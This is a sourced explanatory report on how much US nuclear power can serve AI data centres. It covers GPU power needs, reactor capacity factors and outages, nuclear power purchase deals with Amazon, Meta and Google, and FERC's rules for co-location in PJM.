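# Nuclear power for AI data centres in the United States: spare output, construction cost and lead time

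## How electricity limits computing power, and the terms used to measure a power plant

Nuclear power plants supply about a sixth of US electricity. For most of their history they sold it through utilities to homes, shops and factories, but in the mid-2020s technology companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) began to compete for it. A large AI data centre draws as much power as a city, day and night, and can be built and running in about two years. Reactors produce large amounts of steady power, but a new one takes far longer to build. The companies have signed contracts for the output of running reactors, backed the reopening of closed ones, and invested in designs not yet built in the United States.

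### Why AI computing needs so much electricity

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training it means adjusting those numbers against data, and running it means using them to produce an answer. Both require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which are done on accelerators, chips specialised for this arithmetic. The best known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA designs. Each operation moves electric charge through transistors and uses a little energy. Practically all of that energy turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needs more electricity to remove it.

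Engineers also pack the chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. A cabinet of 72 GPUs, a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about as much as 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research institute Epoch AI. A cabinet in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kW. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major makers had sold by the end of 2025, together with their cooling and other equipment, would need about 30 gigawatts (GW; one GW is a million kW) when running at full capacity. That is close to the peak demand of New York State.

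Better chips offset some of this. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year and finds that demand for computing has grown faster. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months by Epoch AI's count, a factor of 3.3 a year. The ratio of the two factors is about 1.4, which is close to the yearly gain in efficiency, though the match may be partly luck because different sites have held the two records. This suggests that a site whose power supply stopped growing could still add perhaps 40% a year to its computing capacity if its owner kept replacing the chips. The rest of the recent growth in computing capacity has come from increased power capacity.

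Training also concentrates electricity demand in a few places, because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, which is easiest on one campus. This constraint is less strict than it once seemed, since Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Companies are still planning multi-gigawatt sites.

### How many accelerators run on one gigawatt

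The conversion starts from a whole cabinet, or rack, because a GPU cannot work without the processors, memory and switches around it. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. NVIDIA lists its thermal design power, the level for which engineers size the wiring and cooling, as 227 kW at the highest setting.

1. Dividing 227 kW by 72 gives 3.15 kW for each GPU with its share of the rack.
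2. Storage, management machines and the network between racks add about 14%, on the ratio that Epoch AI took from the design of an earlier NVIDIA system. That makes 3.6 kW.
3. Cooling, power conversion and lighting come next. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run unusually efficient buildings, and by 1.4 for most others. The total is 4.3 to 5.0 kW.
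4. One gigawatt divided by that figure runs about 200,000 to 230,000 GPUs.

A server manufacturer's catalogue supports the upper end. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a block of 1,152 of these GPUs for every 5 megawatts (MW), or about 230,000 per GW.

NVIDIA advertises a much higher number, 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW, or 400,000 per GW. The difference comes mostly from how tightly an operator manages the power. Racks seldom all peak at once, so NVIDIA's software holds GPUs below their maximum and shifts unused power from one rack to another. In its own tests on running a model, NVIDIA set aside only 101 kW per Vera Rubin rack. The company acknowledges in its documentation that training leaves less unused power to share. The 400,000 figure is best read as a favourable case for data centres that mostly answer users' requests, and 200,000 to 230,000 per GW as the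 figure for a site that must be able to run everything at full power. At the lower figure, one AP1000, the 1.1 GW Westinghouse reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, could run about 220,000 to 250,000 of the newest GPUs.

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power unless the chips are alike. The previous generation of NVIDIA rack draws 132 to 140 kW, according to HPE, so by the same calculation a gigawatt could run 320,000 to 400,000 of those older GPUs. It runs fewer of the new GPUs, but they do more work. Computing power is usually compared in units of the H100, an NVIDIA chip that went on sale in 2022. By the makers' ratings for 8-bit arithmetic, one Rubin GPU equals almost nine H100s, and a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs equals about 1.8 to 2 million H100s.

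### The largest campuses, and how long they take to build

Epoch AI estimates that the world's five largest AI data centres were all in the United States at the end of November 2026.

| Campus | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing (thousands of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019 |
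| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

IT power covers the computing hardware alone. A power plant has to supply the whole facility, which needs 20 to 50% more. Colossus 2 would need about 1.5 to 1.9 GW at full load, which is more than one AP1000 reactor can deliver but less than two can. The table also shows that computing power per megawatt varies between sites. Abilene gets more than 1.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as New Carlisle, where Amazon has installed its own Trainium chips.

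These are the institute's outside estimates, based on satellite pictures, permits and company statements. They should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). They also go out of date quickly. That ranking, from early November, listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Its largest projected campus by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power.

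The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years, based on Epoch AI's data. Colossus 2 is an example of a fast build. Epoch AI's records list it with no computing capacity in February 2025, the equivalent of 280,000 H100s that October, and nearly 1.5 million by late November 2026, 21 months after the first entry.

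Two years is therefore a reasonable yardstick for any source of power, with some allowances. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which leaves out the time a developer spends finding a site and negotiating for power. A campus also opens building by building, so it does not need all its power on the first day. Developers can also use one source of power until another is ready. Stargate Abilene, for example, was designed to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later. A reactor that is finished late may still find a customer, but that customer will already be running on another source of power.

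### Capacity, energy and the existing fleet

*Capacity* is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment, in MW or GW. Reactor capacity is usually given as a net figure, which excludes the power used by the plant's own pumps and other equipment. *Energy* is power multiplied by time. A plant that delivers 1 GW for one hour produces 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). At that rate, it would produce 8.76 million MWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year of 8,760 hours.

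No plant does quite that, because reactors stop for refuelling and repairs. The *capacity factor* expresses how close a plant comes:

capacity factor = energy produced in a period ÷ (capacity × hours in the period)

An AP1000 with a capacity factor of 91% produces about 8.8 million MWh a year, almost exactly what a constant load of 1 GW would use. But the reactor produces nothing during a refuelling outage, so the data centre needs another source of power then, usually the grid. Data centres also use less than their full capacity, typically 60 to 80% of it on average.

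The United States has 94 operating reactors at 54 plants in 28 states, with a combined net capacity of 98.4 GW, according to *U.S. nuclear industry*, a page from the federal Energy Information Administration. In 2025 they ran at an average capacity factor of 91%, which works out to a little under 800 TWh, and produced 17% of the country's electricity. Only three of the reactors have come online since 1996.

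EIA's *The United States operates the world's largest nuclear power plant fleet* (2025) lists the same 94 reactors with nearly 97 GW of capacity and 19% of the power sector's generation. The extra gigawatt or so in the newer figure may not be real output. The owners of Palisades in Michigan and Crane in Pennsylvania, two closed plants with restart plans, already report their reactors to the agency as operating but "out of service".

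The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database, a few of them abroad, have a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, about a fifth of the capacity of the US nuclear fleet.

### Time and money

A reactor's *construction time* runs from the first structural concrete to commercial operation. Its *lead time* starts much earlier, with the decision to go ahead, and includes choosing a site, ordering the large components and obtaining a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Announcements often quote the construction time. EIA estimates that the NRC's review takes up to five years and construction five years or more, so a project that did one after the other could take a decade even without delays.

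*Overnight cost* is what a plant would cost if it could be built in a single night, so that no interest built up. Analysts usually give it in dollars per kW of capacity. *Financing cost* is the interest and return that the owner owes on money spent before the plant earns anything, and it rises the longer construction takes. Suppose the overnight cost is a round $8,000 per kW, spent evenly over the construction period, and the owner pays 8% interest. The total cost by opening day is about $9,400 per kW if construction takes four years and about $11,100 if it takes eight.

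Converting a plant's price per kW into a cost per MWh requires a yearly capital charge and a capacity factor. The plant that opened after four years cost $9,400 per kW. A yearly charge of 8%, roughly enough to repay the money with interest over 60 years, comes to $752 per kW. At a capacity factor of 90%, each kW produces 7.9 MWh a year, so the plant has to earn about $95 per MWh to cover its capital. A plant at half the price, $4,700 per kW, but with a capacity factor of only 30%, would need $376 a year from 2.6 MWh at the same 8% charge. That is $143 per MWh, about 50% more than the first plant. Both figures exclude fuel, staff and repairs.

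Data centre companies mostly deal with the second kind of price, because they buy electricity through a *power purchase agreement* (PPA), a long-term contract for a plant's output that normally sets a price per MWh. At $100 per MWh, again a round number, a campus that drew 1 GW all year would pay $876 million for its electricity. Epoch AI estimates that building such a campus costs about $30 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computing hardware. A year's electricity costs little by comparison, so a developer can afford to pay well above the ordinary price for power that comes early, and gains little from cheap power that comes after the chips are out of date.

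A PPA may add no power to the grid. If a company contracts for the output of a reactor that would have run anyway, that output is *reallocated supply*, and the reactor's previous customers must find their electricity elsewhere. *New supply* is output that would not otherwise exist. It can come from an uprate (a licensed increase in the power of an operating reactor), the restart of a closed reactor, or the construction of a new one. New reactors can be large, like the AP1000, or small modular reactors, which have a capacity of up to about 300 MW and which their designers intend to build largely in factories. A customer that builds a data centre in two years needs to know how much new supply each route can provide, at what cost, and how soon. Any unused output from reactors already running would be available soonest, so the first question is how much of it there is.

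## How fully existing US reactors are used

US reactors have little output to spare. EIA gives their 2025 capacity factor as 91%. They generated 784.8 TWh that year, according to *US Electricity*, a post on the Motley Fool's discussion forum. That is an average of 89.6 GW. NukeWorker, a website for people in the industry, uses the power levels that operators report daily to the NRC to calculate capacity factors of 91.2% for 2025 and 91.4% for 2026 up to late November. The remaining 9% still averages several gigawatts, but these figures don't show whether a data centre could use any of it.

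### How the fleet went from 50% to 90%

Reactors used to be idle far more often. The figures in this table up to 2002 come from EIA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2011*, and those for 2012 and 2019 come from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

| Year | Capacity (GW) | Generation (TWh) | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 22.7 | 84 | 53.5% |
| 1985 | 79.4 | 384 | 58.0% |
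| 1990 | 99.6 | 577 | 66.0% |
| 1997 | 99.7 | 629 | 71.1% |
| 2002 | 98.7 | 780 | 90.3% |
| 2012 | 101.4 | 769 | 86.4% |
| 2019 | 98.1 | 809 | 93.4% |
| 2025 | 98.4 | 785 | 91% |

Between 1990 and 2002, US nuclear capacity hardly changed, but yearly generation rose by 203 TWh, about what 23 AP1000 reactors would produce. The fleet once had a large reserve of unused output, but its owners were using most of it by 2002. Since then, the capacity factor has fluctuated between 86% and 93%.

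Shorter refuelling outages explain perhaps 40% of the fleet's gain of about 14 percentage points in capacity factor between 1995 and 2025. Workers have to shut down a US power reactor and open its vessel to replace the fuel. The average outage lasted 66 days in 1995, 81 days in 1997 and 40 days in 1999, according to EIA data in Statista's *Average length of refueling outages for nuclear plants in the United States* (2023). The average since 2000 is 37 days, based on the 1,587 outages in NukeWorker's *Outage Performance & Seasonal Trends*. For a reactor that refuels every 18 months, cutting the outage from 66 days to 37 adds 29 days of operation out of about 548, or 5.3 percentage points of capacity factor.

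Operators also lengthened the time between refuellings. Many reactors used to refuel about once a year. They now typically do it every 18 to 24 months, according to EIA (2022). A 37-day refuelling outage takes up 10% of a reactor's time on a 12-month cycle, 6.8% on an 18-month cycle and 5.1% on a 24-month cycle.

Fewer breakdowns and better management made up much of the rest, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. Gallier (2022), in *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, credits operational improvements with most of the fleet's rise in productivity since the mid-1980s. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, a survey of individual reactors, points to market pressure, better technology and the sharing of good practice. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, large operators bought reactors from small ones. Constellation, now the largest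 nuclear operator, runs 21 reactors that once belonged to seven companies. Only two US reactors had a capacity factor above 90% over 1992–1994, compared with 54 of the 92 surveyed over 2022–2024.

Some of the improvement comes from how reactors are counted. According to EIA's *Nuclear Energy* notes (2016), the agency counts a reactor as operable while it holds a full-power licence, even if it stands idle for years. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, shut its five active reactors in 1985 and did not bring the last one back until 2007. All five stayed in the total while idle and pulled the average down. Retiring idle reactors raises the average by removing them from the total. In 2013 owners retired four reactors, and three of them, Crystal River 3 in Florida and San Onofre 2 and 3 in California, had already been idle for more than a year. The fleet's capacity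 factor rose by 3.5 percentage points that year, a relative gain of 4%, while generation rose by only 2.6%.

### What takes the missing 9%

Refuelling accounts for about two thirds of the unused capacity. NukeWorker lists about 59 refuelling outages a year. At 37 days each, they take up roughly 2,180 of the 34,310 reactor-days that 94 reactors have in a year, or 6.3%.

Operators usually plan to be quicker than this. According to *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026), a post on NukeWorker's forum, 22 refuelling outages in autumn 2025 were scheduled to last an average of 29.4 days but took 36.4. The outage at Braidwood 1 in Illinois lasted 17 days, and the one at Surry 1 in Virginia lasted 78. Outage lengths vary this much because plants use the shutdown for repairs and upgrades that they cannot do while the reactor runs, and a problem with any of these jobs can delay the restart. In 2022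 one such outage at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee lasted 121 days.

Unplanned outages lower the fleet's capacity factor by about one percentage point. Core Content counted 38 of them in autumn 2025, totalling 171 reactor-days, an average of four and a half days each. If the count covers July to December, as NukeWorker's autumn season does, that is 1% of the fleet's time. A few long outages can raise the figure in some years. A transformer fire in March 2024 kept Waterford 3 in Louisiana offline for 59 days, according to EIA's *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (2024). Sequoyah 2 in Tennessee stopped in July 2024 for what became a major generator repair, and was still offline the following April.

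That leaves about 1.5 points of the 8.8 missing from NukeWorker's 2025 figure. This remainder is only a rough estimate, since the refuelling share is a long-run average and the share for unplanned outages comes from a single season. It covers the time that reactors spend running below full power, for several reasons:

- **Fuel near the end of its cycle.** As the fuel runs down, a reactor eventually cannot hold full power, and operators let the output drift down until the refuelling date. They call this coastdown. The NRC's status report for 17 February 2026 listed Fermi 2 in Michigan at 93% for this reason, five weeks before its outage began. The NRC's report for 16 April had Braidwood 2 down to 79%.
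- **Maintenance and testing.** Some repairs need lower power but no shutdown. Prairie Island 1 in Minnesota was at 44% for maintenance on 18 May 2026, according to the NRC.
- **Warm weather.** A plant condenses its steam with water from a river, lake or cooling tower. Warmer water makes the turbine less efficient, and environmental permits can limit how hot the discharged water may be. The NRC's figures only partly capture the effect, because they measure the power of the reactor, and the turbine can lose output while the reactor stays at 100%.
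- **Low prices or low demand.** When wind or hydropower is plentiful, a few operators turn their reactors down. They seldom gain much by it, because fuel is a small part of a nuclear plant's cost and the other costs continue.

The NRC's daily figures do not include a separate total for the last two. Without changes to the plant, a new customer could use only the part of the missing 9% that operators hold back because prices are low. That output is available when other electricity is also cheap, and all four kinds of reduction together lower the fleet's average output by only about 1.5 GW.

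### Why the idle capacity is not a steady supply

The unused 9% of the fleet's 97 GW capacity is 8.7 GW, equal to the demand of about five campuses the size of Colossus 2. Most of it is unavailable because it belongs to reactors that are shut down for refuelling or repair, and the amount varies greatly with the season. In NukeWorker's daily records since 1999, the capacity factor averages 78.9% in April and 96.6% in August. For a 97 GW fleet, that means about 20 GW is missing in April and 3 GW in August. Output has a similar dip in autumn, and nearly 20 GW was offline on 5 November 2024 (S&P Global, 2024).

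A data centre that runs all year can count only on the spare output available on the tightest day, and on some winter days existing reactors have almost none. Peterson (2026), in *Nuclear plants reported few outages in the first three weeks of January*, reported for EIA that outages across the country came to 1.1 GW on 6 January 2026. Palisades, which had not yet restarted, accounted for nearly three quarters of that, so the rest of the fleet was missing only about 0.3 GW. NukeWorker recorded 98.7 GW of output from 99.0 GW of capacity that day, the fleet's best on record.

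Operators refuel reactors in spring and autumn because people use less heating and cooling then. Spreading refuelling more evenly over the year would not produce any more electricity, and it would take reactors offline in summer and winter, when electricity demand is highest.

### How the choice of rating changes the percentage

A reactor's capacity factor depends on which rating is used as its full capacity. EIA mostly uses *net summer capacity*, the steady output a plant can supply at the time of peak summer demand, when its cooling water is warm. The American Nuclear Society uses the *design electrical rating*, the nominal net output that the utility specified for the plant's design. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025) defines both. The design rating is usually higher, so the same output gives a lower capacity factor.

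A reactor's capacity factor can exceed 100% when its rating is lower than the output it can reach. For example, cold water can raise a plant's winter output above its summer rating. Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland averaged 101.3% of its design rating over 2022–2024 because its owner had not updated the rating after earlier uprates. With a current rating, the figure would be a few percentage points lower, according to the American Nuclear Society. Lowering a damaged plant's rating can also make its capacity factor look better. After a transformer fire, Waterford 3 could run at only 94% power on a temporary replacement, and the industry body that collects the data agreed to count that level as 100%. The plant's rating fell from 1,173 to 1,102 MW, so the same output now gives a capacity factor about 6% higher.

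The fleet's 91% capacity factor has a similar weakness. It is the average output of 89.6 GW divided by the EIA's capacity total of 98.4 GW, which includes the idle Palisades and Crane reactors. Without them, capacity is about 97 GW, the capacity factor is 92.4%, and the gap between capacity and average output is 7.4 GW instead of 8.7 GW. Measured against the design ratings of the 94 running reactors, which total about 99.4 GW, the capacity factor is 90.1%.

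### What the fleet would gain by matching Duke Energy's best year

The best operators' results are one guide to how much the fleet could improve. Duke Energy (2026), a utility with 11 reactors in the Carolinas, reported a record capacity factor of 96.9% for 2025. If the whole 97 GW US fleet had matched that instead of running at 91%, it would have delivered another 5.7 GW on average.

That comparison mixes two sets of ratings. The plant capacities that Duke Energy lists add up to 10,773 MW, but the design ratings of the same 11 reactors in the American Nuclear Society's survey add up to 11,212 MW. Assuming the company calculated its record from its own list, the same output is 93.1% of the design ratings. The possible gain shrinks when the fleet and Duke are on the same basis:

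| Basis | Fleet in 2025 | Duke in 2025 | Gain if the fleet matched Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages as published | 91% | 96.9% | 5.7 GW |
| Without Palisades and Crane | 92.4% | 96.9% | 4.4 GW |
| Design ratings | 90.1% | 93.1% | 3.0 GW |

Even 3 GW would be useful, as it is about the output of three new large reactors. But a single year is weak evidence that Duke can sustain this performance, and even weaker evidence that other operators can match it. A loss of 3.1% across 11 reactors is equivalent to 124 reactor-days. On cycles of 18 to 24 months, 11 reactors need between five and seven refuellings in a typical year, which would take 200 to 270 reactor-days at the national average of 37 days each. Duke must have had fewer or shorter outages than that, or made up some of the loss with winter output above its ratings. At least one of its reactors, Oconee 1, did not refuel in 2025 and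 ran continuously from November 2024 into March 2026, according to NukeWorker's *Continuous operation matching 18/24 month cycles*. A good result in one year may therefore be partly due to refuelling that falls in the next.

In POWER's *Duke Energy's Nuclear Playbook*, Duke's chief nuclear officer, Steven Capps, attributed the company's performance to sustained spending on maintenance and equipment and stricter control of risks. Other companies could copy these practices. But the same 11 reactors had averaged only 91.1% of their design ratings over 2022–2024. Individual reactors' output can change far more than Duke's average did. Callaway in Missouri rose from 66% of its design rating in 2019–2021 to 89% in 2022–2024, while Prairie Island 1 fell almost 20 points to 75%. More than half of the reactors in the American Nuclear Society's survey did worse in the second period than in the first.

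Constellation is probably a better guide to what a large fleet can sustain. Its 21 reactors averaged 93.9% of their design ratings over 2022–2024, though outdated ratings at Calvert Cliffs raise that figure slightly. If every US reactor did as well, average output would be about 3.7 GW higher than in 2025. Age does not seem to rule this out, since the ten oldest reactors in the survey averaged 93.2%. But most of the extra output would come from fewer idle weeks in spring and autumn, spread across dozens of plants with different owners. A company that wants a gigawatt of steady power from the existing fleet therefore has to buy output that other customers already use, or pay to increase the reactors' capacity.

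## Selling existing nuclear output to data centres

A contract for a running reactor's output only changes who gets the electricity, unless the buyer's money also pays for extra capacity or keeps open a reactor that would otherwise have closed. Extra capacity is easy to check because the companies announce it in megawatts. It is much harder to establish that a contract prevented a closure, because that depends on what the owner would have done without it.

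### Which owners can sell, and what they have sold

Regulated or publicly owned utilities hold about 60% of US nuclear capacity. State commissions set most of these utilities' prices to cover a plant's costs plus a return, and in exchange the output serves the utility's own customers. Duke Energy's reactors in the Carolinas work this way. A data centre there normally buys from the utility's whole mix of plants and cannot reserve a reactor without the regulator's consent.

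The other 40% belongs to companies that sell into wholesale markets or negotiate their own contracts. Constellation owns about 22 GW, Vistra 6.4 GW, PSEG 3.8 GW and Talen 2.2 GW. Three plants that NextEra and Dominion run outside their regulated businesses add 4.4 GW, for a total of about 39 GW.

Large buyers have signed contracts for much of this output since 2024. The table separates existing output from the capacity the same deals are meant to add. The figures for Google and Oracle come from World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026), those for Walmart from Data Center Frontier's *Nuclear Momentum Meets the Megawatt Test* (2026), and the rest from the companies' announcements.

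| Buyer | Plant (owner) | Existing output (MW) | Added capacity (MW) | Term | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (Talen) | 1,920 | 0 | to 2042 | under way, full amount by 2032 |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois (Constellation) | about 1,090 | 30 | 20 years | June 2027 |
| Meta | Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio (Vistra) | 2,176 | 433, partly at a third plant | 20 years | late 2026 |
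| Unnamed company | Comanche Peak, Texas (Vistra) | 1,200 | 0 | 20 years | late 2027 |
| Google | Several plants (Constellation) | 2,700 | 890 | 15 years; 20 for the added capacity | first added capacity by 2028 |
| Oracle | Point Beach, Wisconsin (NextEra) | part of the plant's 1,200 | – | – | needs state approval |
| Walmart | Dresden, Illinois (Constellation) | 146 | 30 | two 15-year terms | 2029 and 2030 |

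Excluding Oracle's share, these buyers have contracted for about 9.2 GW of existing output and 1.4 GW of added capacity, so roughly 87% of the total is output that the plants already produce. Google's deal has the largest share of new capacity, about a quarter of its 3,590 MW according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026). The other 2,700 MW may not all be nuclear, because Constellation described the source as its fleet in the region, where it also owns gas plants.

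Subtracting 9.2 GW from 39 GW leaves about 30 GW. Some of that is also committed, for example to Wisconsin utilities that buy from Point Beach and Connecticut utilities that buy from Millstone. Perhaps 25 to 30 GW is open to new long-term buyers, though all of it has customers today, many of them on contracts of a few years or less.

### How the power reaches the data centre

Most of these contracts use the grid. A typical one works like this:

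1. The reactor feeds its full output into the grid, and its owner sells that output at the market price.
2. The data centre connects to the grid wherever it stands. It buys the electricity it uses at the market price and pays the local utility for the use of its wires.
3. The two companies settle the difference between the market price and the price in their contract. If they agreed on $80 per MWh and the market price is $50, the data centre pays the reactor's owner another $30. If the market price is $100, the owner pays back $20.

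In some contracts the reactor's owner acts as the data centre's electricity supplier and bills it at the agreed price. Either arrangement fixes the price but does not speed up the grid connection. A campus that takes two years to build may still have to wait for a substation or a transmission line.

*Co-location* could shorten that wait. The developer builds the campus beside the power plant and connects it on the plant's side of the *point of interconnection*, the boundary between the plant's equipment and the public grid. The campus takes the power it needs, and the rest flows to the grid. When the reactor stops, the campus has to shut down, run its own generators or draw from the grid.

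In *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*, Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, attribute the appeal of co-location to speed, since a new power plant can wait years for a grid connection and an existing one already has it. PJM operates the grid and power market across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, a region with many reactors and data centres. By November 2024, it had received study requests for nearly 8.5 GW of proposed co-located load, according to *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*, by the law firm Sidley.

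### Amazon and Talen at Susquehanna

Talen owns 90% of Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant of about 2.5 GW in north-eastern Pennsylvania. A Talen subsidiary developed a data centre campus next to the plant, and in March 2024 Talen announced that it had sold the campus to Amazon for $650 million. Amazon could take up to 960 MW directly from the plant, nearly 40% of its output, in steps of 120 MW over several years. One reactor could supply the campus while the other refuelled.

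The plant's connection agreement allowed 300 MW of co-located load. In June 2024 PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, to approve an amendment raising the limit to 480 MW. Two utility groups, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying for it, and estimated that this could shift up to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. Talen replied that the campus would take no power from the grid and so owed nothing for it.

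FERC rejected the amendment on 1 November 2024 by two votes to one, on fairly narrow grounds. Anyone who wants to depart from PJM's standard connection agreement must show why the particular case requires it, and the majority found that PJM had not done so. The decision left the original 300 MW in place and did not forbid co-location elsewhere. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, warning that the rejection would harm grid reliability and the country's position in AI. FERC upheld the decision in April 2025.

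Two months later, Talen and Amazon announced a new contract for 1,920 MW of the plant's output, twice the original maximum, with delivery over the grid. Talen sells the electricity to Amazon as its retail supplier, and the local utility, PPL Electric, delivers it and charges for the service. FERC's refusal therefore ended Amazon's exemption from grid charges. The companies planned to move the existing campus onto the grid in spring 2026, once engineers had rearranged the transmission connections. Amazon can also use the power at other sites in Pennsylvania.

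Talen expects its contract with Amazon to bring in about $18 billion over its life. If deliveries grow steadily to the full amount in 2032, Amazon will buy roughly 220 TWh by 2042, which implies a price of about $80 per MWh. If deliveries grow faster, Amazon would get more electricity for the same money, and the price would be nearer $70.

### FERC's rules for co-location in PJM

The Susquehanna decision covered only one agreement, so other developers still had no general rules. FERC opened a wider case in February 2025. On 18 December 2025 it found PJM's tariff, the rulebook for its services and charges, unjust and unreasonable. The tariff did not make clear what a generator had to do to serve a co-located customer, or what anyone should pay. As a result, local utilities had treated similar projects differently, according to FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and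 Paper Hearing* (2026).

Under FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), every co-located data centre connected to the grid must have transmission service. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* counts four options, three of them new:

- Full network service covers the data centre's entire demand, including the part that the reactor normally supplies, and the charge is based on that whole amount.
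- Interim service is for a customer that wants full service but will accept interruptions until PJM and the utilities finish the necessary grid upgrades.
- Firm contract demand reserves a fixed number of megawatts from the grid.
- Non-firm contract demand gives access to the grid only when firm customers do not need the capacity.

A 1,000 MW campus that reserved 200 MW of firm service, for example, would pay a much smaller share of grid costs, but would have to cut its demand by 800 MW almost at once if the reactor tripped. PJM can end service to a customer that twice fails to reduce its demand when instructed.

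FERC filled in many of the details on 18 June 2026, and some of them make co-location less attractive for existing reactors. *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders*, by PJM lawyer Stanisz (2026), lists two important conditions. The plant cannot begin supplying the campus until any necessary grid upgrades, protection systems and meters are in service. Unless the campus takes full network service, the plant must also first give up its capacity rights for the output that goes to the campus.

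Those rights let a plant earn PJM's capacity payment, which rewards generators for being available when needed. Wilson and colleagues give the 2025/26 price as $269.92 per MW per day, so a reactor that assigned 1 GW to a campus would give up nearly $100 million a year. The data centre might make up the loss from savings on its own capacity charges, but the arrangement no longer avoids grid costs so easily. FERC also allows a generator to disconnect from the grid entirely and serve its customer alone, but this is hardly practical for a reactor, which relies on outside power for its safety systems and has to stop for refuelling.

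FERC may weaken the case for building beside a plant in another way. On the same day in June, it asked PJM whether flexible data centres elsewhere on the grid should have access to the same kinds of interruptible and limited service. If PJM extends these services to them, a developer willing to reduce demand on request will not need a site next to a reactor to qualify.

PJM has been slow to introduce the new services. It proposed a start date of 1 June 2029 and argued in an April brief that it needed the time to procure capacity for the firm service (PJM, 2026). FERC asked for better reasons and told PJM to consider starting the interim and non-firm services sooner. FERC's *Notice of Extension of Time* (2026) then moved the deadline for part of the remaining rules from August to 16 November, but PJM committed to filing the terms for interim service in August.

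A separate PJM plan would have curtailed large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November PJM filed a broader proposal to study new power plants and large customers together, in one year instead of two, and asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). An association of corporate energy buyers, which represents some of the customers the proposal is meant to help, argues that it would slow connections for both power plants and customers (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). A developer who wants to build beside a PJM reactor still cannot be sure of the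 final terms or of when all the new services will begin.

### Who pays when output changes hands

Suppose a new data centre uses a constant 1 GW and signs a contract for the output of an existing reactor. The region now needs another 8.8 TWh a year and has no new plant to produce it. Other power stations have to run more, and in PJM these mostly burn gas. An efficient gas plant typically emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so the extra generation would emit about 3.5 million tonnes a year, even though the owner can report that the data centre runs on nuclear power.

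Electricity prices tend to rise too, because the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone. Capacity prices have risen even more sharply, from $28.92 per MW per day in 2024/25 to $269.92 in 2025/26. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres, including ones not yet built, accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers had to pay for capacity that year.

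The nuclear contracts are not the direct cause of this, because a data centre that bought its electricity on the open market would raise demand by the same amount. PJM's other customers also do not lose a cheap source of power, since Talen and Constellation were already selling at market prices. Customers in regulated territory would lose more directly, because they pay for a reactor according to its costs, and a utility that sold the reactor's output to someone else would have to replace it at current prices.

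The stronger complaint is that companies able to finance new power plants are buying from old ones. Wilson and colleagues cite estimates that PJM will add only 2 to 3 GW of supply a year against 5 to 7 GW of new data centre load, which would widen the gap by 2 to 5 GW each year. These forecasts are uncertain. PJM had planned to procure 6,800 MW of new supply as a backstop, but may now seek as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

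Oracle's plan at Point Beach is meant to address the complaint. NextEra sells the plant's output to Wisconsin utilities, whose customers face rising costs. Oracle would take over part of the output and says it would absorb about $300 million of the increase, according to World Nuclear News. The other customers would save money only if the replacement electricity costs less than Point Beach's output. Wisconsin's Public Service Commission has to approve the arrangement.

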